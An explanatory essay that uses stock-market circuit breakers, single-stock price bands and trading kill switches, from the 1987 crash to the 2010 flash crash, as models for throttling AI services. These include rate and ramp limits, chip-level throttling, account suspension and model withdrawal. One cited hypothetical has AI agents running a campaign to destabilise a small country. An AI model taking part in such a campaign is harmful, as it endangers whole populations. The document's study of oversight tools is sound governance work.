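# Stock-market circuit breakers and trading kill switches as models for throttling AI services

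## What a trading halt is, and what it means to throttle an AI service

A trading halt is a period in which nobody may trade a particular share, or any share at all, on a stock exchange. An exchange is an organised marketplace for company shares, where almost all trading now happens by computer. Officials call some halts on the spot, while others follow from a rule the exchange published in advance, which stops trading for a set number of minutes if prices fall by a set percentage. A rule of this kind that covers a whole stock market is called a market-wide circuit breaker. US markets adopted theirs after the crash of October 1987.

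South Korea's circuit breaker halted share trading on two consecutive days in July 2026. The first halt came on 28 July, after the KOSPI, the main index of Korean share prices, stayed more than 8 percent down for over a minute. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), falls of 8 and 15 percent each stop trading for 20 minutes, after which a ten-minute auction collects orders and sets a single price for the restart. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The next day the index again fell by more than 8 percent, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes from 12:31 p.m., according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Traders could have known that morning what would trigger a halt, how long it would last, and how the market would reopen.

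Throttling an AI service means limiting how fast or how much people can use it, or who can use it, without switching it off. AI companies do this every day for commercial reasons. Throttling for safety, under rules known in advance, is still mostly a proposal.

"Circuit breaker" can also mean a software pattern in which a program stops calling another service after repeated failures, or a model-training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when that processing is heading toward harmful output. Neither meaning applies here.

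### Why prices can fall without news

To buy or sell shares, an investor sends an order specifying the share, the quantity and often a price. The order goes to a broker, a firm allowed to pass orders on to an exchange. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, and it waits in the exchange's order book until somebody takes the other side. A market order trades at once, at the best price waiting in the book. Some waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share all day and earn the small gap between their two prices. A market is liquid when plenty of orders are waiting close to the current price, so that people can trade quickly without moving it much.

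Suppose buyers are waiting at $50.00, $49.95 and $49.90, each for 1,000 shares. A market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up the order at $50.00, and the next seller can get $49.95, a tenth of a percent less. Now suppose the buyers below $50.00 get nervous and cancel, leaving $47.00 as the next-highest offer to buy. The same sale now takes the price down 6 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

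Most large price moves happen this way, at least over short intervals. *What really causes large price changes?* traces most of them to gaps between the prices in the order book, and finds that large moves caused by large orders are very rare. A rival explanation is that large moves come from a big surplus of buying over selling, or the reverse. *Large stock price changes* tests this on moves of more than five standard deviations, using US trading data from 1997 and order-book data from 2002 from Island, an electronic market. It finds little support for the rival explanation and concludes that thin order books accounted for the moves.

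News does not explain much about price jumps either. *Stock price jumps* (2008) compared price records with 93,698 news items and found that neither company news nor market-wide news could account for the frequency or size of the jumps. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) reports seven or eight jumps per stock per day, compared with one news item every three days.

Most of these jumps are small, however, and are large only relative to a stock's usual minute-to-minute movement. Sellers may also have known something even when there was no news. When *The endogenous dynamics of markets* extrapolates to jumps far bigger than any in its data, jumps that follow news become more common than those that don't. The Korean falls of July 2026 had reported causes, including doubts about technology companies' spending on AI. The evidence therefore shows that buyers' withdrawal alone can move prices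 a long way, but not how much it contributes to any particular crash.

The difference matters because a pause can only help with some falls. If buyers have stepped back because they are frightened or can't tell what is going on, fifteen minutes may bring them back. If the companies really are worth less, the pause only delays the lower price. Kodres writes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the time-out was originally meant to let people clear their heads and perhaps stop prices from overshooting, and that nobody expected it to change the direction of prices. Kodres adds another benefit, which may be more dependable. A pause gives the systems that process trades time to catch up, and lets the clearing house check whether its member firms can pay their debts and call for more money from those with losing positions.

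A stock index is a number that tracks the prices of a list of shares. The S&P 500, for example, tracks about 500 large US companies. An index future is a contract whose value depends on the index's level on a later date, so a trader can use it to bet against the entire market without trading any shares. In the United States, index futures trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and many of the shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Kodres points out that if one of these markets slows or stops, its users move to the other, so a halt has to cover both at the same time.

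### Stopping a market, a stock or a firm

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all stocks, including those whose prices are holding up, when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, lists the thresholds on its investor page *Stock market circuit breakers*. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., when trading continues. A fall of 20 percent at any hour ends trading for the day.

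Limit up–limit down (LULD) forbids trades in an individual stock outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5 percent band and an average of $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the price, the rule stops only sudden moves. A stock could lose a third of its value over a day in small steps without triggering a pause.

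A kill switch stops all activity by a single trader or trading program at once, regardless of prices. The trigger is the participant's conduct, such as a program sending orders its owner never intended. The broker is the natural place to catch this, since every order from the program passes through the broker's systems, and the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

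A narrower stop affects fewer bystanders, but using it requires knowing more. Triggering a market-wide halt requires only one number, the index, and no theory of what has gone wrong. A kill switch stops only the firm at fault, but someone has to work out quickly which firm that is.

Korea also has a different kind of measure, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, while other trading continues. Xinhua reported that sidecars took effect on both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market on 28 July, before the KOSPI fell far enough for a full halt. The sidecar is perhaps the closest of these market stops to throttling, because it restricts one way of using the market and leaves the market open.

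### How an AI service reaches its users

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. The provider loads copies of the weights onto servers with specialised chips. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and the servers do it anew for every question. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

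Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer's account. A company might build a tutoring app or a coding tool on the API, in which case the provider knows the company but may not know its users. AI agents also use the API. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. Each step typically needs another request to the model, so slow responses slow the agent down. An agent may send hundreds of requests for a job that a person started with one sentence.

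All of this puts the provider in something like an exchange's position, since every use of the model passes through its systems. This is true only while the provider keeps the weights private. In *Deployment corrections*, an early catalogue of ways to restrict a model after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for openly released models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on their own machines without going through the provider.

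### Where a provider can slow it down

The request rate is the easiest place to intervene, and providers already do. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists how much business customers may use its Claude models per minute. For Claude Fable 5.2, the standard limits range from 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens to 13,000 requests and 4 million input tokens, depending on the customer's usage level. A program that exceeds the limit gets an error message and has to wait. Anthropic also sets monthly spending caps, from $500 to $200,000. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher one.

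Anthropic also applies "ramp limits", which cap how fast a customer's usage can grow. The ceiling is the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, so a sudden surge can hit it well below the ordinary limit. Like LULD, ramp limits compare current activity with the recent past and allow gradual change. AI services therefore already use published rules to restrict customers automatically. Anthropic says these rules are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity, but they measure volume, so a customer doing something dangerous at a modest pace would never trigger them.

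A provider can also cut the computing power behind the model, most crudely by assigning fewer servers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer method, which uses controls inside the chip to restrict its memory system while it runs. In a simulation of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, tightening a single control to an eighth of the normal level cut performance by up to 80 percent. Some controls mainly slowed the stage at which a model reads its input, and others the stage at which it writes its answer. The operator of a throttled system can then either deliver the same quality more slowly, which allows time for an investigation, or keep up the speed by switching to a weaker model. Ma and colleagues prefer throttling to shutting down the chip, which would also stop harmless work running on it. No chip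 on sale has these controls, and the study does not address how to detect when they should be used.

A provider can also restrict a single capability and, like the Korean sidecar, leave other uses alone. O'Brien and colleagues list filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the amount of text a model can consider at once, and removing customers' ability to retrain the model. Barring a model from browsing the web or calling other software would leave it able to answer questions but much less able to act.

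A provider can also restrict an organisation's account, one project within it or a single key, according to a survey of four large providers in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Anthropic's misuse policy escalates from throttling an account to suspending it and then terminating it. Account restrictions are the counterpart of the trading kill switch, and they can be more precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

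Finally, a provider can withdraw the whole model. This is harder than it sounds, because a large model runs on many machines and, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. Of all the measures, it also does the most damage to people who have done nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built and, in some industries, cost lives. In one of their invented scenarios, a company takes a milder course when it learns that agents running on its model are behind a campaign to destabilise a small country. It brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except customers on a list it drew up earlier, such as emergency services.

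None of these measures applies to every AI provider at once, whereas a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in every US stock. A customer whose model slows down can try a competitor's, much as a trader who can't sell shares can sell futures.

### From switches to rules

Most of the means of slowing an AI service already exist. Ansari judges that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing inference, including rate limits, account controls and suspension, rely on technology already in commercial use. This assessment assumes that the provider cooperates and that the user is not especially skilled. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the service itself.

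AI services lack the written rules that come with a circuit breaker, which set out who may stop the service, on what evidence, how far, and how it restarts. Perez (2026) builds a legal theory on such rules in *The Law of Stop*, arguing that a stop is an institution and only incidentally a device. Two events in the summer of 2026 gave the argument some force. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from all users because it could not sort them by nationality. In July the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress.

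The question is whether stops that people agree on in advance, and that tighten in steps, can do for AI services what they do for markets. Answering it starts with their effect on markets, which is less settled than their long use might suggest.

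## The 1987 crash and the market-wide circuit breaker

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, to close at 1,738. The worst one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 percent. The Dow had lost 31 percent and US shares had lost about $1 trillion in value since the previous Tuesday's close. President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, 60 days to find out what had happened. The report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report, set out the reasoning behind the US rule on market-wide halts.

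The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders expected and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, and shares in likely takeover targets dropped. This news justified lower prices, but hardly the loss of more than a fifth of the market's value in a day. The task force noted that only 3 percent of US shares changed hands during the episode, so it concentrated on how the markets worked and left the economic causes largely to others.

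### How selling spread between Chicago and New York

Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors ran with computer models. The models were designed to shift a portfolio from shares to cash as prices fell, with further sales if prices kept falling. A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Most funds did this by selling index futures in Chicago, which was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares in New York.

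By the close on Friday 16 October, the market had fallen about 10 percent. Investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion under portfolio insurance, so even at the lower figure the models required $12 billion of sales. The funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew roughly how the models worked and could see the backlog, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

Index arbitrage carried the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 280 while the futures trade at 275. Leaving aside interest and dividends, an arbitrageur can buy a futures contract, sell the matching shares and keep the 5-point difference, which at $500 a point comes to $2,500. The purchases push the futures up and the sales push the shares down until the two prices meet. On a normal day this keeps the two prices close together. In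 October 1987, when funds sold futures in Chicago, arbitrage also pushed share prices down in New York, and under the funds' models that drop required more selling in Chicago.

Before trading opened on Monday, almost $500 million of sell orders had piled up in DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system. Many specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in each share, did not start trading in their shares during the first hour. The published index therefore still used Friday's prices for those companies, which made the futures look far cheaper than they were and drew in more arbitrage selling. Later that morning, one institution also began selling shares directly, in thirteen batches worth almost $1.1 billion. According to Financial History (2018), this was Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, selling from General Motors' $33 billion portfolio.

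DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, fell behind at about 2 p.m. Arbitrageurs could no longer rely on selling their shares quickly, so they stopped buying futures. This reduced the selling of shares in New York but also left fewer buyers for futures in Chicago. The futures dropped far below the value of the shares, and people who might have bought shares held off. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading, and the futures finished the day down 29 percent.

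The extent to which portfolio insurance caused the crash is still disputed. On Monday portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange floor's own dealers. But Kodres notes that later studies questioned the strategy's influence, and the task force's own figures for other countries don't fit its account well. Share prices fell 21.7 percent in Britain and 44.7 percent in Australia that October, compared with 21.5 percent in the United States. The task force thought it predictable that foreign markets would follow New York, but that doesn't explain why Australian shares fell twice as far.

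### The halts nobody had planned

Tuesday may have mattered more than Monday for the rule that followed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised before the opening to supply the financial system with money, and the Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. The futures then fell 27 percent between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. At their lowest they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was around 1,700. That morning the New York exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own accounts, so the traders who would normally have bought the cheap futures stayed away. The task force compared the gap to a billboard warning share investors that prices had further to fall.

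By midday, trading was stopping piecemeal. Individual shares had opened and closed repeatedly all morning. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11:45 a.m. under a rule requiring at least 80 percent of the shares in its index to be open. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended futures trading half an hour later, partly because of a rumour that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close.

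The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes while the futures market was shut, then lost almost 100 points in half an hour after it reopened. Those two moves alone don't show that closing the futures market protects shares. The restriction on DOT had also looked like protection for shares, but it had helped cause the futures collapse that then frightened off share buyers. The task force concluded that shares, index futures and options are in effect one market, and that halts had to cover all of them together.

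It worried even more about payments. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and collect from the losers to pay the winners. Two New York investment banks waited until late on Tuesday afternoon for about $1.5 billion from the CME's clearing house. False rumours spread that clearing houses were failing, and some banks hesitated to lend. According to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998), the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks also had delays.

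The Brady report gave three reasons for halting trading under a rule made in advance. First, a halt would give people time to check who was still solvent. Second, it would give bargain hunters time to notice the shortage of buyers and work out what shares were worth. Third, the rule would affect how investors behaved long before any crash. Portfolio insurers had assumed they could always sell huge amounts quickly with little effect on the price, and it would be harder to build a strategy on that assumption if a published rule stopped trading in a steep fall.

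The task force accepted that halts can trap investors who want to sell and can interfere with hedging, which means taking one position to limit the losses on another. But it argued that October had brought halts anyway, when the order system clogged, telephone lines jammed and dealers stopped responding. It preferred planned halts to being "at the mercy of the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This is a good argument for having a rule, because the task force compared planned halts with what really happens in a crash rather than with smooth trading. It gives little help in deciding how far prices should fall before the rule applies.

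### Fixed points and a rising index

In March 1988 the White House gave a new group 60 days to make its first report (White House, 1988). The group's members came from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They recommended stopping all trading in shares, options and index futures for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. Gould (1988), testifying on the group's behalf that June, warned that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating.

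The New York exchange adopted these thresholds in October 1988 as Rule 80B. The CME adopted matching halts for its S&P 500 futures, lasting one hour after a 30-point fall and two hours after a 50-point fall, along with a half-hour pause after a 12-point fall. The Chicago Fed explains that futures usually react to news first, so the extra pause gave share prices time to catch up.

The Dow stood at about 2,100 when the rule began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*. A 250-point fall was then about 12 percent of the index, and a 400-point fall was about 19 percent. By July 1996 the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent, because the index had risen while the point thresholds stayed the same.

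The group had foreseen this and had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12 and 20 percent, according to a later report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The exchanges made no significant change until July 1996, when they halved the length of the halts but left the thresholds alone. Regulators urged them that July, and again in October, to raise the thresholds. The exchanges settled on 350 and 550 points, which the SEC approved in January 1997 while saying they were still too low. A rule shared by every exchange is probably harder to update than one controlled by a single exchange, since here the exchanges had to agree on the size of each increase.

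| Adopted or approved | First halt | Second halt | Closure for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 points (about 12%): 1 hour | Dow down 400 points (about 19%): 2 hours | None |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 400 points (7%): 1 hour | None |
| January 1997 | 350 points (4.5% by October): 30 minutes | 550 points (7.1% by October): 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10%: up to 1 hour | Dow down 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day after 2 p.m. | Dow down 30% |
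| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | S&P 500 down 13%: 15 minutes | S&P 500 down 20% |

A related rule, the "collar", went further out of date. It restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points in either direction, which was 2.3 to 2.7 percent in 1988 but well under 1 percent by early 1998. The exchange's original proposal would have let it adjust the number to stay near 2.5 percent, but it never did. The collar applied 20 times in 1991 and about 310 times in 1997, more than once per trading day. The exchange also had a "sidecar", which held back computerised program orders for five minutes after a 12-point fall in the futures. It operated 37 times in 1997, and the Working Group found that the orders it held back had never been lopsided enough to justify stopping trading in even one stock.

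Any limit written as a fixed number has this weakness if the quantity it measures keeps growing, and that includes Anthropic's ordinary per-minute limits.

### 27 October 1997

Rule 80B stopped trading for the first time nine months after the exchanges raised the thresholds. Financial turmoil in Asia had made investors nervous about American profits, and the Dow, which had closed at 7,715 the previous Friday, fell all day. At 2:36 p.m. it was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a second halt. That halt was supposed to last an hour, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early, the only time the rule has caused it to do so. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2 percent.

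In 1988, the thresholds for the first and second halts were equivalent to falls of 12 and 19 percent. Measured from Friday's close, falls of that size would have been about 926 and 1,466 points. The market had closed for the afternoon after a fall too small to trigger even the first halt by that standard.

The Working Group called the first halt an unnecessary interruption. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 percent on eleven earlier days since 1945, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). Brokers had enough cash, and the trading systems were keeping up with orders. Most traders waited during the half-hour halt. When trading resumed, half of the S&P 500 shares listed in New York were open within two minutes, compared with six minutes on an ordinary morning the week before. The next day the Dow fell at first, then rose 337 points on record volume.

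The second halt may have done some harm by making traders rush to sell before it began. S&P 500 shares fell by 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt and by 0.10 percent a minute between the two. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened. This looks like a magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches and so make it more likely. Sellers had more reason to rush the second time, because the halt would leave them holding unwanted shares overnight rather than for half an hour.

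The Working Group said only that there appeared to have been some magnet effect. The fastest falls came in bursts and eased just before 3:30 p.m., when the effect should have been strongest. At 1:59 p.m., before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the threshold and then recovered about 70 points. Firms that traded using quantitative models told SEC staff that the approaching halts had not made them sell more. One afternoon can't settle the question, especially since prices were already falling fast.

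Closing early caused its own problems. Investment firms use the day's final prices to value what they own and to manage their risks, and some contracts require trades at the close. Few such contracts expired on October 27, but the Working Group thought losses could have been severe if many had. The Chicago Fed also worried about mutual funds, which pay departing investors according to closing prices. If an early close held those prices artificially high, investors would have a reason to withdraw their money immediately, and the funds might have to sell more shares to pay them.

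### From points to percentages

New thresholds took effect on 15 April 1998, at falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow. Every quarter the New York exchange converted the percentages into points, using the index's average close over the previous month. In April these were about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, the Los Angeles Times reported. The new rules also made a halt less likely to last through the close. A 10 percent fall stopped trading for an hour if it came before 2 p.m., for half an hour between 2 and 2:30 p.m., and not at all after that.

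Percentage thresholds adjusted for the rising index but not for the New York exchange's greater capacity. By 1998 the exchange could handle five times the trading volume of October 1987, so a fall that might once have overwhelmed its systems no longer did. The Chicago Fed suggested a more direct trigger, which would halt all trading once a certain share of New York's stocks had stopped trading, much as the Chicago options exchange had done in 1987. Since nearly everything was trading normally on 27 October 1997, this trigger would probably have left the market open. But it could also act late, after the disorderly halts it was meant to prevent had begun.

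Coordination was also still incomplete. The CME stopped its futures from falling more than 20 percent in a day, while the New York Stock Exchange allowed shares to fall 30 percent. A trader might hold options that lost money in a crash and futures that gained the same amount. If the market fell between 20 and 30 percent, the options would keep losing money but the futures would stop gaining, and the trader would have to find cash to cover the difference during the crash.

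The next revision lowered the thresholds, after a sudden fall of 9 percent in May 2010 had failed to reach the existing 10 percent threshold. The SEC approved today's thresholds in 2012, along with replacing the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and recalculating the thresholds daily. In 1998 the regulators had said that a 7 percent fall did not justify closing the market, but since 2012 a fall of that size has been enough to stop trading. The two positions can be reconciled, because the regulators had objected to losing the rest of an afternoon, and the first two halts now last 15 minutes.

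### The rule today

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 7,000. Today's thresholds are then:

- Level 1, a fall of 7 percent: 7,000 × 0.93 = 6,510
- Level 2, a fall of 13 percent: 7,000 × 0.87 = 6,090
- Level 3, a fall of 20 percent: 7,000 × 0.80 = 5,600

If the index falls to 6,510 at 11 a.m., trading stops everywhere for 15 minutes. Each share then reopens through its own auction, so some may start trading a little later. If the index then falls to 6,090 at 2 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes. From 3:25 p.m., neither level triggers a halt, so that the market can close normally at 4 p.m. A fall to 5,600 at any hour closes the market for the day.

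Rises never cause a halt, however steep. The thresholds reset each day, so a decline spread over many days can also never trigger one. If the index closes at 6,300 after losing 10 percent, the next day's Level 1 threshold is 5,859. Between 1962 and the exchanges' 2021 study, the S&P 500 lost 7 percent or more during a trading day only 16 times, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

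Each exchange has its own copy of the rule, and options exchanges must stop when share trading stops. When the market first hit the 2012 thresholds, in March 2020, the exchanges had to halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. The futures rules have moved closer to the rules for shares. In October 2020 the CME widened its overnight price limit from 5 to 7 percent to match Level 1. It also began reopening its main S&P 500 futures five minutes before the end of a 15-minute halt, so that people entering orders for the share auctions could see a current price.

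The exchanges considered several other triggers, including the price of S&P 500 futures and of large funds that follow the index. They rejected anything that people trade directly, because a brief shortage of buyers for that one product could stop the whole market by mistake. An index of 500 companies is harder to distort, but it still has to be calculated correctly. In 2022 one company calculated it, using three data centres but no fully independent backup. The exchanges acknowledged this as a single point of failure, and the company agreed to arrange a separate calculation.

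The SEC made the rule permanent on 16 March 2022, after nearly ten years as a pilot. Its order covered the New York Stock Exchange, and other exchanges, such as NYSE Chicago, adopted the same terms. An advisory subcommittee had suggested returning Level 1 to 10 percent in 2016, but the SEC kept it at 7 percent.

Nikolova (2018), in *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part in circuit breaker testing*, reported that the exchange could now require some members to join industry-wide tests. The 2022 order that made the circuit breaker permanent requires those firms to take part at least once a year. They must confirm that they can receive the messages that stop and restart trading, process the relevant market data, and send orders normally after a halt, or report what they could not do. The exchange must also take part.

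The exchanges must also keep checking whether the thresholds still make sense. Within six months of any halt, they must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 percent, even if trading never stopped, and whenever an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. The New York Stock Exchange omitted continuing reviews from its original proposal. The SEC opened proceedings over the omission in September 2021, and the exchange added the reviews five months later.

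## The 2010 flash crash and price bands for single stocks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow lost more than 5 percent in five minutes, then regained nearly all of it in about a minute and a half. During this "flash crash", some investors sold shares in large companies for a penny each. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, and US exchanges responded to the crash by adding circuit breakers for individual stocks.

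### One large order in the futures market

Prices had drifted down all day, with traders worried about Greece's finances and the British election. At 2:32 p.m., according to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a mutual fund company began selling S&P 500 futures to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, the most heavily traded of these futures, worth about $4.1 billion. A computer program handled the sale and was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount earlier that year.

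Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they had at the start. The extra volume made the program sell faster. Meanwhile, buyers who wanted to keep the contracts were disappearing, and the waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The selling took the index down about 3 percent in four minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*).

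At 2:45:28 p.m., just after the E-Mini reached its low for the day, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The system is designed to pause trading before stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, can set each other off. When many of these orders are set at nearby prices, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry training body, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could occur. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, although the mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m.

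This is probably the most encouraging case for very short halts. The big seller was still selling, so the recovery must have come from buyers returning. But it is only one case, and the price had fallen so far that buyers might have returned without a pause. It also doesn't fit well with the lesson of 1987, that a halt has to cover shares and futures together, because the futures recovered even though nobody paused the stock market. Perhaps five seconds was too short for anyone to move their selling to another market, but long enough for trading programs to place new orders.

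What set off the crash is still disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating E-Mini prices by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The state of the order book triggered the pause in Chicago, so no one had to identify the cause of the crash first.

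### How shares came to sell for a penny

Share prices kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. The table shows the Dow's path, using figures that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, gave Congress five days after the crash (Schapiro 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

| Time on 6 May | Dow | Fall from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 10,707 | 1.5% |
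| 2:42 p.m. | 10,446 | 3.9% |
| 2:47 p.m. | 9,873 | 9.16% |
| About a minute and a half later | 10,416 | 4.2% |
| 3:00 p.m. | 10,405 | 4.26% |
| Close | 10,520 | 3.2% |

Many individual shares fell much further. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell about 37 percent and 3M about 21 percent. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and whose own shares trade all day, were affected most. More than a quarter of them temporarily lost over half their 2 p.m. price.

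The penny prices came from "stub quotes". A market maker that didn't want to buy could post a bid so low that it expected no one to accept it, such as one cent a share. Once the real buyers had gone, the stub quote was the best bid left, so market orders traded against it. Stop-loss orders made this worse. An investor who had asked to sell if a $40 share fell to $36 might have expected to get about $36, but the order became a market order at that point and could trade at any price.

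The real buyers had gone partly because of their own safety measures. Schapiro explained that firms may design trading programs to shut down when prices stop following the patterns the programs were built to exploit, and that some firms withdrew after prices dropped quickly. Stopping may have been sensible for each firm, but when many stopped together, they removed the orders that had been holding prices up.

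The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock if its price fell by roughly 1 to 3 percent within 30 seconds, switching from automatic to manual trading while a dealer looked for more buyers. Other exchanges could keep trading the stock at lower prices. This mattered less in 2005, when the New York exchange handled 79.1 percent of trading in the stocks it listed, than in 2009, when its share was 25.1 percent. Some people thought the slowdown sent orders to venues with even fewer buyers, while others thought it brought buyers in. Schapiro left the disagreement open, but either way, one exchange acting alone could not protect a stock that was still trading elsewhere.

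### Why the market stayed open

The Dow's fall of 9.16 percent did not trigger a market-wide halt. A 10 percent fall would have done so earlier in the day, but after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 percent fall could stop trading.

Today's rule would probably have stopped trading, since the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow and the first threshold is now 7 percent. But an index is a poor way to detect this kind of failure because it averages hundreds of prices. In May 2010, most shares fell roughly in line with the market while a few hundred became almost worthless for some minutes. On a calmer day, the same thing could happen to a handful of shares and hardly move the index.

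No halt had prevented the bad trades, so the exchanges had to undo them. Officials agreed that evening to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the stock's last price at or before 2:40 p.m. They cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). Schapiro's early count was 286 affected securities, which the joint staff report raised to 326.

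Suppose a share last traded at $50 before 2:40 p.m., which made the cut-off for cancelling trades $20. An investor who sold at $19 got the share back, while one who sold at $21 was stuck with a loss of $29. Someone who bought at $19 and resold at $30 had the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and now owed a share that might cost $50. Schapiro observed that cancellation denied a reward to people who had risked buying when everybody else was selling. The problem in the crash was a shortage of buyers, and traders who expect this treatment have less reason to buy in the next one.

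The exchanges also chose the 60 percent figure after the event. They set such cut-offs case by case, so nobody trading at 2:45 p.m. could have known which trades would stand. Schapiro wanted consistent rules known beforehand and, better still, fewer trades that needed cancelling.

### The stopgap of 2010

The SEC approved the first single-stock circuit breakers in June 2010, within weeks of the crash. If an S&P 500 stock rose or fell by 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. Gordon reported that about 30 stocks in the index had fallen that far on 6 May. In September the SEC extended the rule to the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and to some ETFs. The same year it adopted the market access rule, which deals with brokers' faulty orders.

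Such a pause begins only after a stock has already traded at the bad price. It would have limited the number of penny trades on 6 May but could not have prevented the first one, and a single mistaken trade in a healthy stock could trigger it. The exchanges therefore filed a plan in April 2011 to prevent trades outside a permitted price range. The SEC approved the plan, known as limit up–limit down, as a pilot on 31 May 2012. The earlier pauses ended as the new bands took effect, according to the *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs* published by the exchange operator Cboe.

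The new plan combined price bands with trading pauses because prices jump for different reasons. The bands deal with mistakes and moments when there are briefly no buyers. The pauses allow for moves with a real cause, as the SEC explained in an order in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal. If a company has just lost half its value, its share price has to be able to fall by half too. A band alone would leave the stock stuck at the band's lower limit, with sellers unable to find anyone willing to pay that much.

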